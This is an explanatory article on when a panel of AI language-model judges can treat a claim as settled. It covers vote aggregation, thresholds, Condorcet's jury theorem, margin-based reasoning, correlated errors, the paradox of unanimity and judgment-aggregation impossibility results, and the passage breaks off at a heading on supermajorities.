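# When a Panel of AI Models May Report a Finding as Settled

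## Panels of AI models and the decision to call a finding settled

A panel of AI models is a group of two or more language models, or several runs of a single one, that judge the same claim. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, and it will answer almost any question fluently, whether or not the answer is right. People who want more assurance than one answer gives ask several models, or ask one model several times, and combine the results. Panels are used for a wide range of tasks. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists marking students' answers, verifying factual claims and comparing competing answers.

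Suppose the editors of a medical reference give five models the claim that a certain drug interacts badly with grapefruit juice. Each model acts as a judge, which means it assesses a claim or another model's answer. A judge's answer on a single claim is its verdict, which can be "true", "false" or a probability. Four judges return "true" and one returns "false". The editors can print the claim as fact, print it with a note that it is disputed, or leave it out.

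### Combining the verdicts and asserting the result

The editors have to make two decisions to get from five verdicts to a printed entry. One is which aggregation rule to use to turn the judges' verdicts into one verdict for the panel. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, define such a rule as a function from the list of individual judgments to a collective judgment, and they mention the inputs of several AI agents as one thing it might combine. Majority voting is one such rule, and here it returns "true".

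The editors also have to decide whether to assert that result, which requires an acceptance threshold, the level of support or probability that a claim must reach before the panel asserts it. A claim that reaches the threshold is settled, which means the entry reports it as established, with no warning that it is disputed or uncertain. Four votes out of five are enough if the threshold is 60 percent but not if it is unanimity, and the majority rule doesn't determine which threshold the editors should use.

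Majority voting also discards information the editors need, because it returns "true" whether the vote is five to none or three to two. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate the effect for fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Before anyone looks at the votes, the majority has a 93.8 percent chance of being right. If the votes turn out to be eight to six, the chance is 84.5 percent. An editor who prints only what is at least 90 percent likely would print the majority's answer without seeing the count, but hold it back after seeing that the vote was eight to six.

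Working systems use different rules for calling a finding settled. *EdgeJury* (2026) describes a question-answering system in which one model checks each claim in a draft against answers that several models gave earlier. If any of those answers contradicts the claim, the system labels it "contradicted"; the label "consistent" requires at least three supporting answers and no contradiction. Under that rule, the grapefruit claim, with its four votes to one, is labeled "contradicted". *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explicitly separates choosing an answer from deciding whether to give it. The most common answer becomes the panel's answer, and the share of models that gave it serves as a confidence score for the second step. Consumer products that show how far several models agree also need a rule whenever they put a label on a count.

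### Three forms of panel and their origins

A panel can consist of different models that answer the same question, one model that answers it many times, or models that grade another model's answer. Using language models in these ways is recent, though majority votes among computer programs are much older.

Repeated sampling from one model goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). A model working through a problem would usually pick the most likely next word at every step, which gives a single line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues made the choice partly random, generated many lines of reasoning for each question, and took the most common final answer. In one example, the model had to find the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end.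 The single run gave 40 miles, while sampled runs gave the correct answer of 25. With forty samples per question, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on a set of school mathematics problems.

The method rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while mistakes scatter. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples behind the winning answer correlated with accuracy. They proposed treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence, which would help a model "know when it doesn't know". So in 2022 the vote count was already a way both to pick an answer and to decide how far to trust it.

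The name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who wanted a cheap substitute for human raters of chatbots. Their judge compared two answers, scored a single answer, or graded with the help of a reference solution. GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people's choices matched each other. It did worse at grading mathematics, where it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answer it was grading, so a model can make errors as a judge that it would not make when answering the question itself.

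Zheng and colleagues also found that the order of the two answers affected the judges' verdicts. When the answers were very similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after they were swapped only 65 percent of the time. Adding worked examples to the instructions raised that to 77.5 percent, but the team cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". The models of 2023 are long out of date, but that caution applies to any panel.

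*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing a single AI judge with a "Panel of LLm evaluators". Li and colleagues had used several judges the year before, but only large models, and only to compare pairs of answers. The 2024 panel had three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model scored answers independently, and the panel combined right-or-wrong verdicts by vote and scores from 1 to 5 by averaging. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4 alone. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

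The advantage was narrower than those figures suggest. On another question set, Haiku alone scored 0.873, slightly above the panel's 0.867. GPT-4 scored lower partly because of its instructions; telling it not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. Verga and colleagues did establish that a mixed panel can do well without anyone knowing in advance which member is best for the job. Their panel also shows that the forms overlap, because it consists of different models and grades other models' answers.

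### Two ways to fail

A panel can assert something false, or it can withhold a truth by abstaining, which means asserting neither the claim nor its denial. Coverage is the share of claims on which the panel gives a verdict. A stricter threshold reduces the number of falsehoods asserted but increases the number of truths withheld, because some true claims receive exactly the same votes as some false ones, and a threshold based only on votes has to treat them alike.

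Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, measured the exchange on database queries written by AI models. They had labelled data, meaning cases with known right answers that can be used to test or tune a panel. They ran each of 492 queries on ten databases and compared the results with those of a human-written query. Panels of one to six models then judged the queries, accepting a query only if every member voted "correct".

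Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60 percent of the wrong ones. Pairs and triples did slightly better. Panels of four and five accepted few wrong queries but also noticeably fewer correct ones, because each added judge can veto a query. The choice of members mattered at each size, and panels that included the weaker models tended to rank low. Ullah and Serwadda defend unanimity because a wrongly accepted query can corrupt later decisions unnoticed, while a wrongly rejected one goes to a human reviewer. Their argument depends on having a reviewer. For the medical editors, withholding a warning about grapefruit juice may do as much harm as publishing a false one.

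The same tradeoff appears when only the threshold changes and the panel stays the same. In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave multiplication problems to fifty runs of one Llama 3 model and returned "no consensus" whenever too few runs agreed. As they raised the required number of votes, the share of the panel's answers that were correct rose from 61 to 88 percent. They also prove that raising the requirement can never increase the number of questions a panel answers correctly. A stricter threshold makes the panel's answers more reliable only by reducing how many questions it answers.

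### What a given level of agreement is worth

Four votes out of five can be read as an 80 percent chance of being right only if the panel is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove right. A well-calibrated panel is right on about 80 percent of the claims to which it assigns 80 percent confidence.

Answers with high vote shares can still often be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each graduate-level science question fifty times. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its samples on 77 percent of the cases, and 48 percent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. At the same threshold, the error rate was 28 percent for a smaller model in the same family that was told to reason step by step.

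Agreement can also be strong evidence. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven AI judges decided whether a model's final answer in a conversation about images meant the same as a reference answer. They were unanimous on only 27.8 percent of the conversations. The panel's verdict matched that of human annotators on 99.1 percent of the unanimous cases and 94.8 percent of the split ones. Agreement was probably more reliable here because the judges only had to compare an answer with the correct one, whereas GPT-4.1 had to work out hard science for itself. The same vote count can be more reliable in one setting than in another, so a panel's operators need labelled data from their own kind of claim to measure how reliable its agreement is.

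Error correlation, the degree to which judges err on the same claims, limits how much extra judges can add to a panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that together they carried about as much information as two independent judges would, which means the panel's effective number of votes was about two.

Shared mistakes also make a panel look better than it is. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the difficulties that school pupils showed in mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with one another (kappa 0.755 to 0.781) more than with the human consensus (0.524 to 0.597). The higher figures alone would have made the labels look reliable. The extreme case is false consensus, in which every judge agrees on a false claim. Sasahara and colleagues point out that unanimity looks the same to the user whether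 the advisers are all right or all wrong.

### Voters without an opinion beforehand

Shared mistakes are a problem for human committees too, but another difficulty is specific to language models. Theories of voting assume that voters already have opinions. In Dietrich and List's framework, each member *i* has a judgment *J<sub>i</sub>*, and the aggregation rule takes the list of these judgments as its input. The theory doesn't cover where a judgment came from or whether it existed before anyone asked for it. This is a fair simplification for jurors, who usually have a view by the end of a trial and record it on the ballot.

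A chat model may have no fixed answer to record. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game twenty questions. A person playing the answerer thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chat model commits to no object, and a whole set of objects remains compatible with its replies so far. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that an agent whose only memory is the visible conversation cannot both keep a secret word undisclosed and guarantee answers that fit one fixed word. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT's voice mode. In every game, it claimed to have chosen a number but contradicted its own answers.

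The secrets in these games are made up on the spot, whereas information about drugs and grapefruit juice is stored during training in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, so a model can lean steadily towards "true". But it produces a verdict only when asked, and it may produce a different one when asked again. If the editors asked their panel again tomorrow, the four-to-one vote could become three to two. In a test in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge compared fifty pairs of answers ten times each, with identical inputs and the randomness setting at zero, and gave inconsistent verdicts on ten of the pairs. The average rate of changed verdicts was 6.4 percent in that test and 13.6 percent in a separate experiment in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

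Part of voting theory still applies. Sasahara and colleagues note that repeated samples from one model, under fixed settings, are independent draws with a fixed chance of being right on a given claim. The arithmetic of majority voting therefore holds exactly, whether or not the model can be said to have opinions. But the chance of being right varies by claim, and when it is below one half, more samples make a wrong majority more likely. The size of the split doesn't reveal this problem, because a model that is right 30 percent of the time on a claim produces seven-to-three splits exactly as often as one that is right 70 percent of the time.

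## Theory: what a split or unanimous vote says about a single claim

The usual mathematical case for asking several judges instead of one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, and makes two assumptions about the judges. They are competent, which means that each has the same probability *p* of being right and that *p* is above one half. They are also independent, so the fact that one judge is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. (The panel sizes must be odd, to rule out ties.)

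In a panel of three judges who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The total is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. The gain over a single judge is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. For example, if each judge is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time. In very large panels, the share of correct votes is close to *p*, so the majority is almost always right if *p* is above one half.

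The theorem requires every judge to vote, so a panel whose judges may abstain needs a different calculation. It also assumes that the judges are equally accurate. When they aren't, the majority can be less accurate than the best judge. For example, if two judges who are right 60 percent of the time join one who is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79.2 percent of the time. If the editors knew which judge was best, they would do better to ask that judge alone.

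### From the votes to the claim

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right, but editors who already have five verdicts need the probability that the claim is true given those verdicts. In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List (2004) distinguishes the two and derives the second with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

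Suppose *h* judges vote "true" and *k* vote "false". If the claim is true, each "true" vote had probability *p* and each "false" vote had probability 1 − *p*, so the whole set of votes had probability *p<sup>h</sup>*(1 − *p*)*<sup>k</sup>*. If the claim is false, the same votes had probability (1 − *p*)*<sup>h</sup>p<sup>k</sup>*. Dividing the first by the second gives

(*p* / (1 − *p*))*<sup>h − k</sup>*

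By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the vote that the claim is true equal the odds before the vote multiplied by this ratio. If the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the prior odds are 1, so the odds after the vote equal the ratio.

The odds that the claim is true depend only on the margin *h* − *k*, not on the size of the panel or the percentage of votes in favor. An eight-to-six vote has a margin of two, so if the judges are right 70 percent of the time, the odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which gives the 84.5 percent figure. A panel of two judges who agree gives the same figure. The four-to-one vote on grapefruit juice has a margin of three, which makes the claim 92.7 percent likely if the judges are right 70 percent of the time and 98.5 percent likely if they are right 80 percent of the time. A three-to-two vote has a margin of one, so it is only as strong as one judge's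 answer.

List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The second verdict is more likely to be correct because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12. List concludes that someone who cares only about truth should require a fixed margin instead of a fixed proportion. If judges are right 60 percent of the time and the rule requires two thirds of the votes, a large panel will almost never accept a true claim, because the share of "true" votes settles near 60 percent as the panel grows. A fixed margin avoids this problem because the expected margin grows with the panel.

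How large the margin must be depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. These are List's figures for reaching 99 percent certainty:

| Chance that each judge is right | Claim 50% likely beforehand | Claim 25% likely beforehand | Claim 1% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| 75% | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 3 | 3 | 5 |

If five judges are each right 75 percent of the time, a unanimous vote is barely enough to establish an even-odds claim to this standard, and not enough to establish a surprising one. A panel that applies the same vote threshold to every claim therefore holds surprising claims to a lower standard of proof than ordinary ones.

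### When the margin is not enough

The margin formula relies on judges being equally good at recognizing true claims and false ones. List shows that without this symmetry, the same margin can correspond to very different probabilities that the claim is true. If judges accept 90 percent of true claims but reject only 60 percent of false ones, a "true" vote multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 2.25, because the judges also accept 40 percent of false claims. A "false" vote divides the odds by 6. With even prior odds, a three-to-zero vote makes the claim 92 percent likely to be true, while a four-to-one vote, which has the same margin, makes it only 81 percent likely.

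Some of the judges in Ullah and Serwadda's study of database queries were lenient. On a panel of lenient judges, a dissenting vote carries more information than a vote in favor. Judges can also lean toward rejection, and the encyclopedia entry explains why this is likely for very specific claims. If global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, the evidence will usually fit 2.2 or 2.4 about as well, so a sensible judge will often reject the exact figure even though it is true. The competence assumption can then fail for true claims even if the judges do very well on false ones.

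The formula also needs a value for *p*, but the people who run a panel seldom know how accurate its judges are on the claim at hand. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, use the vote itself to help estimate *p*. They start by treating every accuracy between 50 and 100 percent as equally likely, then update on the votes. A close vote in a large jury suggests that the question is hard and so *p* is low. They calculate that a jury that votes 10 to 0 is right with probability 0.9995, while one that votes 56 to 44 is right with probability 0.8839, although its margin is two votes larger.

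For the eight-to-six split, the same method gives about 0.70, well below 0.845. A two-to-zero vote, which has the same margin, gives 0.875. The 0.845 figure holds only for someone who already knows that the judges are right 70 percent of the time on claims exactly as hard as this one. That can't be inferred from a model's average benchmark score, which mixes easy and hard questions. Romeijn and Atkinson's assumptions are more realistic for most AI panels, and under them both the margin and the size of the panel matter. They still assume that no judge does worse than chance and that the judges vote independently, though they mention that unanimity in a small jury might come from "mindless groupthink".

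### Why good panels split

Even under Condorcet's assumptions, most panels of any size will disagree much of the time. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often. They define visible dissent as a vote with at least two judges on each side, partly because a lone dissenting vote could be a single judge's mistake. (The grapefruit vote, at four to one, doesn't qualify.) For *K* judges, with *K* at least 4 and *q* = 1 − *p*, its probability is

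*P*<sub>vis</sub> = 1 − *q<sup>K−1</sup>*(*Kp* + *q*) − *p<sup>K−1</sup>*(*Kq* + *p*)

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one judge is right, and the second is the chance that at most one is wrong. Five judges who are each right 80 percent of the time split visibly on 26 percent of questions, and at least one dissents on 67 percent. With twenty judges who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is correct on more than 99.999 percent of questions, yet the panel splits visibly on about 61 percent.

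As a panel grows, both a correct majority and a visible split become nearly certain. Sasahara and colleagues show that which one does so faster depends on whether each judge's accuracy, *p*, is above or below 4/5. With *K* judges, and *q* as the chance that a judge is wrong, the chance of a near-unanimous vote shrinks roughly like *p<sup>K</sup>* and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(*pq*))*<sup>K</sup>*. The two rates are equal when *p*² = 4*pq*, or when a judge is four times as likely to be right as wrong. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is always more probable than a visible split. Below it, the split becomes more probable once the panel reaches a certain size, which is 6 judges if *p* is 0.6 and 14 if *p* is 0.7. With 14 judges at 0.7, the panel splits on 95.3 percent of questions and has a correct majority on 93.8 percent.

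A panel can be split and still have a correct majority, so the crossing at 4/5 doesn't mark where majorities stop being trustworthy. With fourteen judges, the panel is both split and right on 89 percent of questions. Designers can use the crossing to estimate how often users will see disagreement, but it shifts when accuracy varies across questions. If half the questions have an accuracy of 0.51 and half 0.89, the average is still 0.7, but a correct majority is once again more likely than a split.

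The calculation does show why dissent alone is a poor reason to withhold a claim. If the panel of twenty withheld every claim on which it split, it would lose about six in ten of its verdicts, nearly all of them correct. Its usual splits are 18 to 2 and 17 to 3, which leave no real doubt if the assumptions hold. By the margin formula, even a 12 to 8 verdict is almost certainly right, but judges who are right 90 percent of the time would split that way on fewer than one question in 2,000, so such a vote is reason to suspect that they are much less accurate on that question. A margin counts against a claim when it is small for the accuracy the claim requires, or much smaller than the judges' record would predict.

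As an exception, Sasahara and colleagues advise that a panel presenting a single reconciled answer still show a minority's warning of a potentially serious risk. If one judge out of five had warned about grapefruit juice, the editors might have good reason to mention it, even though the vote would be strong evidence against an interaction.

### How judges can fail together

Judges who never see one another's answers can still make the same mistakes. According to the encyclopedia entry, a lack of influence between votes doesn't guarantee that they are independent in the sense the theorem needs. Jurors voting by secret ballot can't copy one another, but they can all believe the same lying witness. For language models, the common causes of error include shared training data and shared ancestry. Kohli's finding that nine models were worth about two independent votes suggests how strong the effect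 can be.

Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of fourteen judges, each right 70 percent of the time, and varied the correlation between the hidden variables that decide whether each judge is right. Independent judges would all be wrong together on about one in 20 million questions. At a correlation of 0.2 this happens on about one in 2,000, and at 0.5 on about one in 66. The panels also split less often as correlation rose, from 95 percent of questions with independent judges to 82.5 percent at 0.2 and 63 percent at 0.5.

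Unusually few split votes can therefore be a sign that the judges are not independent, but easy questions also reduce the number of splits, and one weak judge who is always the lone dissenter can too. A normal amount of disagreement does not prove independence either. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of four positively correlated judges that splits on 40 percent of questions, while independent judges of the same accuracy would split on 26 percent.

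An obvious way to repair the independence assumption is to consider one set of circumstances at a time. Once the shared evidence and the wording of the question are fixed, the remaining variation in the votes may well be independent. The encyclopedia entry notes that this creates a fundamental tension between the theorem's assumptions. Holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but in some of the resulting circumstances the evidence or wording will be misleading, and each judge will be more likely wrong than right. Repeated runs of one model are independent on any single question, but they face the same problem wherever the model is usually wrong.

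A more realistic version of the theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, allows for this by assuming only that favorable circumstances are more common than equally unfavorable ones. Larger panels still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which circumstances favor the truth, plus half the share in which they favor neither side. If 5 percent of questions mislead the judges, adding judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 95 percent.

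### The paradox of unanimity

Shared failure damages unanimous verdicts more than majorities in general. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a Roman pot found in Britain that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is right 70 percent of the time. However, 1 percent of pots come from workshops that added the element the test detects to their clay, and these pots test positive 90 percent of the time whatever their origin.

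The first few positive results make a British origin more likely, up to about 95 percent after five tests. Further positive results make it less likely, because a test with a 30 percent error rate should have come back negative at least once by then, and an unbroken run suggests that the pot is contaminated. With these figures, the probability falls to about 62 percent after twenty positive results and keeps falling towards 50 percent. This weakening of the evidence as agreement grows past a certain point is called the paradox of unanimity.

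Gunn and colleagues find the same pattern in police line-ups. They take error rates from an experiment with eyewitnesses and suppose that 1 percent of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. Under that assumption, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 percent certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty of a capital crime. The reason given in the Talmud is that sentencing had to wait a day in the hope of new points for the defense, but they argue that the rule also makes statistical sense.

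A calculation with invented figures shows what this could mean for AI judges. Suppose 5 percent of questions fool every model on a panel, and that on the other 95 percent the judges are independent and each right 80 percent of the time. Put 1,000 questions to fifteen judges. They will be unanimously wrong on the 50 trick questions. On the other 950, all fifteen will be right only about 33 times, because 0.8<sup>15</sup> is about 3.5 percent. So 83 verdicts are unanimous and 33 of those are right, which is 40 percent. For a panel of *n* judges, the share of unanimous verdicts that are right is

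0.95*p<sup>n</sup>* / (0.95*p<sup>n</sup>* + 0.05 + 0.95(1 − *p*)*<sup>n</sup>*)

The table also gives the results for more accurate judges.

| Accuracy on the other 95% of questions | 5 judges | 9 judges | 15 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.1% | 71.8% | 40.1% |
| 95% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.2% |

Five independent judges, each 80 percent accurate, would be right on 99.9 percent of their unanimous verdicts. With the trick questions included, the figure never exceeds 95 percent, however accurate or numerous the judges are. It declines towards zero as the panel grows, whereas the figure for the pot stops at one half. The decline is much slower when judges are more accurate on ordinary questions, because good judges often agree for the right reason and their correct unanimous verdicts outnumber the false ones. The two limits differ because a trick question pushes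 every judge to the wrong answer, while the results from a contaminated pot are simply unrelated to its origin.

Meanwhile, the majority verdict improves as the panel grows. If each judge is right on 80 percent of ordinary questions, the majority is correct on 89.5 percent of all questions with five judges and 94.6 percent with fifteen. If the panel of fifteen asserts only its unanimous verdicts instead of its majority verdicts, its false assertions per 1,000 questions fall only from 54 to 50, while its true assertions fall from 946 to 33.

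In this example, a single dissenting vote makes the majority more likely to be right, because it proves that the claim isn't one of the trick questions that fool every judge. The four-to-one vote on grapefruit juice would be right with probability 98.5 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for a five-to-zero vote. The gap is this large partly because trick questions are assumed to fool every judge. If they instead fool each judge independently with probability 90 percent, the gap narrows, and the figures become 94.5 and 91.3 percent.

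Gunn and colleagues conclude that where such failures are possible, a decision rule needs an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. With capable AI judges, an upper limit would discard many more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Five judges who are each right 95 percent of the time on ordinary questions would be unanimous on 785 of 1,000 questions, and rejecting those verdicts would lose 735 correct ones to avoid 50 wrong ones. It would make more sense to treat unanimous verdicts as untested for shared error and check some of them by other means.

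People don't seem to make this correction unaided. *Too Good to Be True* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2026), which is not the similarly titled paper by Gunn and colleagues, reports experiments in which too many signals in one direction could be misleading. Participants did poorly, and groups did little better than individuals. Someone who sees "5 of 5 models agree" is therefore unlikely to discount that agreement for the chance that all five made the same mistake.

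### What a unanimity rule has to assume

The 5 percent in the example is arbitrary, and the real share of trick questions varies greatly by subject. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), first-round votes were unanimous on 29 percent of the questions in MedXpertQA, a hard test of medical knowledge. Of those unanimous answers, 79 percent were wrong, so on questions like these, unanimity is evidence against the answer.

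The case study in *LLMs as a Jury* covers six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that the marking scheme counted as wrong. In two of them, the answer was correct and only its format differed. The other four were real errors, and each came from a habit the models shared. In one, all four models calculated the energy of a reaction correctly but reported it per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. Checking only for agreement cannot catch errors of this kind.

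A rule that treats unanimous claims as settled assumes much more than that each judge is usually right. It also assumes that the claims were reasonably plausible beforehand, that the judges don't accept false claims too readily, and, most importantly, that the all-wrong rate is low. The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every judge on the panel gets wrong. It has to be small compared with the share that every judge gets right, which shrinks with each added judge.

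Suppose the editors want unanimous verdicts to be right 95 percent of the time, and their judges are right 80 percent of the time on ordinary questions. Trick questions may then make up at most about one question in 60 for a panel of five judges, and about one in 540 for a panel of fifteen. To be 95 percent confident that trick questions are within the limit, the editors would need to test the five-judge panel on about 180 labelled claims, and the fifteen-judge panel on about 1,600, without finding any that every judge got wrong.

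## Theory: why a list of separately accepted claims can contradict itself

The vote margin measures support for one claim, but an entry in a medical reference contains many claims, some of which follow from others. A panel that votes on each claim separately can accept claims that cannot all be true, even when each judge's views are consistent.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with three experts who judge claims about the year 2050. Claim *p* is that greenhouse gases in the atmosphere will exceed a certain concentration, and claim *q* is that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. The experts also judge the conditional "if *p* then *q*", which is false only if *p* is true and *q* is false.

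| Claim | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepted, 2 to 1 |
| If *p* then *q* | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepted, 2 to 1 |
| *q* | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejected, 2 to 1 |

Each expert's views are consistent, but the majority accepts *p* and the conditional while rejecting *q*, which follows from them. This happens because each premise has two supporters, but only expert 1 supports both.

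The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the modern study of this problem to courts. Suppose a defendant is liable exactly when a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. A majority of judges can find that the contract forbade the action and a majority can find that the defendant did it, while a majority can still find the defendant not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma.

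Numerical estimates have the same problem. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
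| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Median employment times median productivity is 2,756 billion, but median GDP is 2,900 billion, because the first two medians come from expert 3 and the median GDP comes from expert 1. Average employment times average productivity is 3,090 billion, but average GDP is 3,016 billion, because expert 2 combines the highest estimate of employment with the lowest estimate of productivity, and multiplying the averages ignores that pairing. A panel of models that reported the median or average of each quantity would report three figures that don't satisfy an equation every model accepted.

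### Six conditions that no rule can meet together

Dietrich and List show that the problem also arises under aggregation rules other than majorities, medians and averages. They set out six conditions that a good rule might meet.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every combination of individually consistent answers | Using the median only when the judges fall in the same order on every question |
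| Collective rationality | The panel's answers are consistent | A majority vote on each claim |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which judge gave which answers | Letting one judge decide everything |
| Pairwise neutrality | If one camp's answers prevail over another's, the same camp would still prevail if the two camps swapped answers | Accepting a claim on fewer votes than its denial needs |
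| Issuewise independence | The verdict on each question depends only on the answers to that question | Deriving *q* from the votes on *p* and the conditional |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a judge switches to the panel's answers, those answers stay the same | Averaging |

Averaging violates the last condition. If half the judges estimate 10 and half estimate 20, the average is 15, but it rises above 15 when one judge switches from 10 to 15.

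They prove that no rule meets all six conditions if the questions are sufficiently connected. Questions are connected enough if some set of answers to three or more of them is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one answer is removed. The climate claims qualify because any two of *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*" can be true together, but not all three.

Giving up only neutrality allows some strange rules. For example, a panel could accept *q* and the conditional whenever at least one expert does, accept *p* only when all three do, and accept the denial of any claim that gets too few votes. This rule never produces a contradiction, and it meets the other five conditions. But with the votes in the climate table, the panel would forecast an ice-free Arctic Ocean, which two of the three experts reject.

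Even rules like that are impossible if the claims are more closely connected, as in a list containing *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*", "*p* or *q*" and their denials. Suppose a rule must work for all consistent judges, decide every claim consistently and in isolation, and adopt any complete set of answers that all the judges share. Only a dictatorship, in which one fixed judge decides everything, meets these conditions. Dietrich and List (2018) explain in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* that the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting is a special case of this result.

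In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List consider independence and reinforcement monotonicity the most contestable of the six conditions. Independence requires ignoring the votes on *p* and the conditional when deciding *q*, which seems odd because those two claims are reasons to believe *q*. But independence helps prevent manipulation. If votes on one claim affect the verdict on another, a voter can misreport their view of the first to change the verdict on the second. An AI panel needs this protection less if its judges cannot see one another's answers and do not know how the editors will combine them.

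Contradictions also become rarer as a panel of independent and competent judges grows, because each majority verdict is more likely to be correct and true claims cannot contradict one another. Operators of AI panels can't count on this, because the panels tend to be small and their members share mistakes.

### Deriving conclusions and repairing contradictions

One way to give up independence is to vote only on the premises and derive the rest. In the climate example, the panel accepts *p* and the conditional by majority and therefore accepts *q*. In the GDP example, it takes the medians of the first two quantities and multiplies them to get 2,756 billion. The results are consistent whenever the premises are logically independent of one another.

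The drawback is that a panel can assert a claim that most or even all of its judges reject. Dietrich and List's 2018 paper gives a case with three premises, each accepted by two of three people. Each person rejects a different premise, so nobody believes that all three are true, yet the procedure concludes that they are. The result also depends on which claims count as premises. A court can look to the law to decide this, but in a system as interconnected as the climate or the economy, there may be no clear way to decide.

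A panel could instead take the claims in a fixed order, vote on each one that earlier verdicts leave open, and derive the others. With the climate votes, the result depends on which claim comes last. If *q* is last, the panel accepts all three claims. If the conditional is last, the panel accepts *p* and rejects *q*, so it has to reject the conditional. If *p* is last, the panel accepts the conditional and rejects *q*, so it has to reject *p*. A system that checked a draft from top to bottom in this way could reach different conclusions if someone rearranged the paragraphs.

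Another approach is to choose the consistent set of answers closest to the judges' own. The Hamming rule does this by picking the set that goes against the fewest individual votes. In the climate example, reversing any one of the three majority verdicts removes the contradiction, so the rule reverses the one with the smallest margin. All three margins are a single vote, so the three options tie. If seven judges instead accepted *p* by five to two, accepted the conditional by four to three and rejected *q* by five to two, the rule would reject the conditional.

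This is a reasonable choice if the judges are about equally accurate on every claim, since the margin then measures the strength of the evidence. But the rule weights each item on the list equally, so stating the same claim twice in different words would double its influence.

### Supermajorities

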